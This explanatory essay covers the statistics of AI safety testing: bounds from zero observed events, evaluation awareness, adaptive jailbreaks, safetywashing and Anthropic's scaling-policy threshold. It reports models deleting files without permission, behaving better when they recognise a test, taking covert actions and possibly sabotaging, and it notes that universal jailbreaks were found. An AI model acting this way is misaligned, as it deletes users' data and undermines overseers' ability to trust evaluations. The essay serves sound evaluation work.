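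Failure to complete an attack is much weaker evidence of inability than success is of ability. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, but the later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that such a jump does not always require a new model release, so a chart with one point per release can miss it.

Other tests measure how much a model helps a person. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the report's finding that non-experts with AI are almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Readers also need the starting rate to judge the danger, since 1% to 5% and 15% to 75% are both fivefold increases.

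### What zero events can show

For unwanted behaviour the best possible result is zero events, but that does not mean the true rate is zero. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

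| Clean trials | Upper limit on the rate | Events this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million uses takes about three million independent trials in which it never occurs. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, 1,000 runs spread across 20 scenarios count as only 20 trials. If the behaviour never occurs in those runs, the upper limit on its rate is 14%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give.

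Low rates are also hard to compare. If an old model misbehaves three times in 1,000 trials and its successor never does in another 1,000, the difference could easily be due to chance. The split would have to be at least six to none to meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. A test that already yields zero cannot show further improvement, so testers need about ten times as many trials to measure each tenfold drop in the rate.

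Public use supplies far more trials, but events count only if someone notices and reports them. If people report a share d of events, and nobody reports any in n uses, the upper limit on the event rate becomes 3/(dn). With 10 million uses and a 1% reporting rate, there could have been 300 events. METR (2026) relied partly on several weeks of public use without major incidents when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The lack of major incidents is good evidence against conspicuous disasters, which people would probably report, but much weaker evidence against sabotage that is hard to notice.

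The same arithmetic applies to a dispute described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Several users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files without permission, and an OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and resulted from unsafe configurations. Both sides could be right, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million uses would still produce about ten incidents in 10 million. Calculating a rate from the reports requires knowing the total number of uses.

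### When models recognise tests

A falling rate of misbehaviour can also mean that models have become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8%. If a successor recognises 60%, the measured rate is 4%, even though both models behave the same in real use.

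Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The model may have recognised the test in a larger share of transcripts, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

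Models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after new training. They also found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less frequent, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the drop.

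The problem had become worse by early 2026. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been poor evidence. METR's review of the sabotage report recommended investigating the issue more deeply. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

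Testers can exclude transcripts in which a model mentions being tested, but this misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so, and the remaining tests may differ from those removed. It is better to run old and new models on the same realistic tasks and report how often each model recognised a test alongside how often it misbehaved. If recognition has risen sharply, a record low rate of misbehaviour is not comparable with earlier rates.

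### Attacks that nobody tried

A model that withstands 98% of a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attack outside that set. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

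The Center for AI Safety reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards "within hours", before OpenAI released the model to the public in July 2026. A universal jailbreak bypasses a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem before the release. A perfect score against the same jailbreaks would confirm the repair but would be weak evidence about how quickly AISI could find another.

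The time testers need to find a successful attack is more useful for tracking progress, as long as their skill, tools and access stay similar. If they find nothing in 100 hours and their chance of success is the same every hour, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3% per hour, so the average search could still be as short as 33 hours.

A safeguard can also stop covering part of what it should while its test score stays the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. A laboratory test score applies to real use only if the same safeguard is running there.

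### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety scores rise because models become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined models' scores on common capability benchmarks into one number per model, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation as possible. They then calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark. This correlation compares two rankings of the same n models:

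ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 0.9.

The correlation between capability and safety scores was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore set a record on it just by training a larger model, and then present the record as progress in safety. The paper calls this "safetywashing." For WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, the correlation was strongly negative, because more capable models contained more knowledge that could be misused.

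A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may really give fewer false answers. But a record score should be compared with the score expected from the model's capability, not just with the previous record. Suppose scores on a safety benchmark have risen by 1.5 points for each point on the ECI. A new model with an ECI 6 points higher should gain 9 points from capability alone. If it gains 14, the other 5 need a different explanation, such as better safety training or chance.

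Developers improved models' capabilities and increased safety training over the same years, so a correlation between capability and safety scores cannot show which change raised the safety scores. A low correlation does not prove that a safety test is good either, because a benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero.

Ren and other researchers designed the MASK benchmark (2025) to separate safety from capability. It first uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest.

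### A threshold close to the estimate

Safety policies often attach obligations to a number. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contribution. By the time it reaches that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development, as Rodriguez explains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

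1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR reviewed that part of the report in November. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

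The published estimates give Anthropic's position some support, since all were below 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from Haiku 5.5's. METR's own estimate of 1.9 also includes models that finished training after July 15, so in August Anthropic had less evidence of acceleration.

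*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based evaluations of automated research had saturated. Such a test can help rule out a danger if a model fails it, but once a model passes, the test can no longer do so, even though passing does not prove the danger. The first condition also covers progress that Anthropic expects, and the company said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

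METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true ratio is above 2. If the uncertainty in its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that it is. If the true ratio were 2.1, showing that it is above 2 would take about 40 times as much independent data, and the pace would probably have changed long before anyone could collect it.

The ratio depends on its definition as well as the data. METR compares recent progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was faster in an earlier period, the ratio under Anthropic's policy would be lower than 1.9. If AI was already contributing a lot by 2025, progress without it would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the ratio would be higher. METR measured only well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall capabilities.

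Comparing the current pace with the pace without AI gives yet another figure. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, and AI would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.6. Benzinga describes Anthropic's August statement as this kind of comparison. The company could therefore be right that AI had not doubled its speed, even if its progress was almost twice as fast as before.

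Outsiders cannot check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company for access. In a statement on METR's findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands relative to the policy.

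A conclusion about risk can be right even if the published case for it is poor, as an earlier review by METR shows. Anthropic had concluded in its February report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

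### Acting before the threshold

A company can avoid arguing about whether 1.9 is close enough to 2 by deciding in advance how much doubt it will accept. Let p be the probability that it has crossed the threshold, L the harm from crossing it without safeguards, and C the cost of adding safeguards too early. Acting has the lower expected cost if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

If the loss from a missed crossing is nine times the cost of early safeguards, the company should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 10%. At METR's estimate, that probability is near 40%, so the company should act unless the cost of early safeguards is at least two thirds of the loss from a missed crossing.

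A simpler rule is to act when the 95% interval first includes the threshold. This is cautious because it means acting at a probability of about 2.5%, which makes sense if L is 39 times C. The rule gives companies a reason to measure precisely, since a wide interval triggers safeguards sooner. However, a very noisy test would trigger them almost permanently. A company might then ignore the rule, or switch to a measure whose interval is narrow only because it leaves out most of the uncertainty.

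Safeguards take time to build, so the decision to build them has to come before models reach the threshold that requires them. If a horizon doubles every d months and safeguards take m months, work must start when the horizon is at the threshold divided by 2^(m/d). For example, if the threshold is an 80% cyber horizon of eight hours and safeguards take six months, then with AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, work has to start when the horizon is about 3.3 hours.

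That leaves no room for a jump above the trend. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at AISI's November rate and 23 months at its February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving every task of eight hours or more in the suite. Even if its true 80% horizon was somewhat shorter than eight hours, a plan based on either trend would have allowed far too much time. To allow for both a sudden doubling of the horizon and growth at the fast end of AISI's range (a doubling every 4.1 months), the company would have to start when the horizon reached about 87 minutes.
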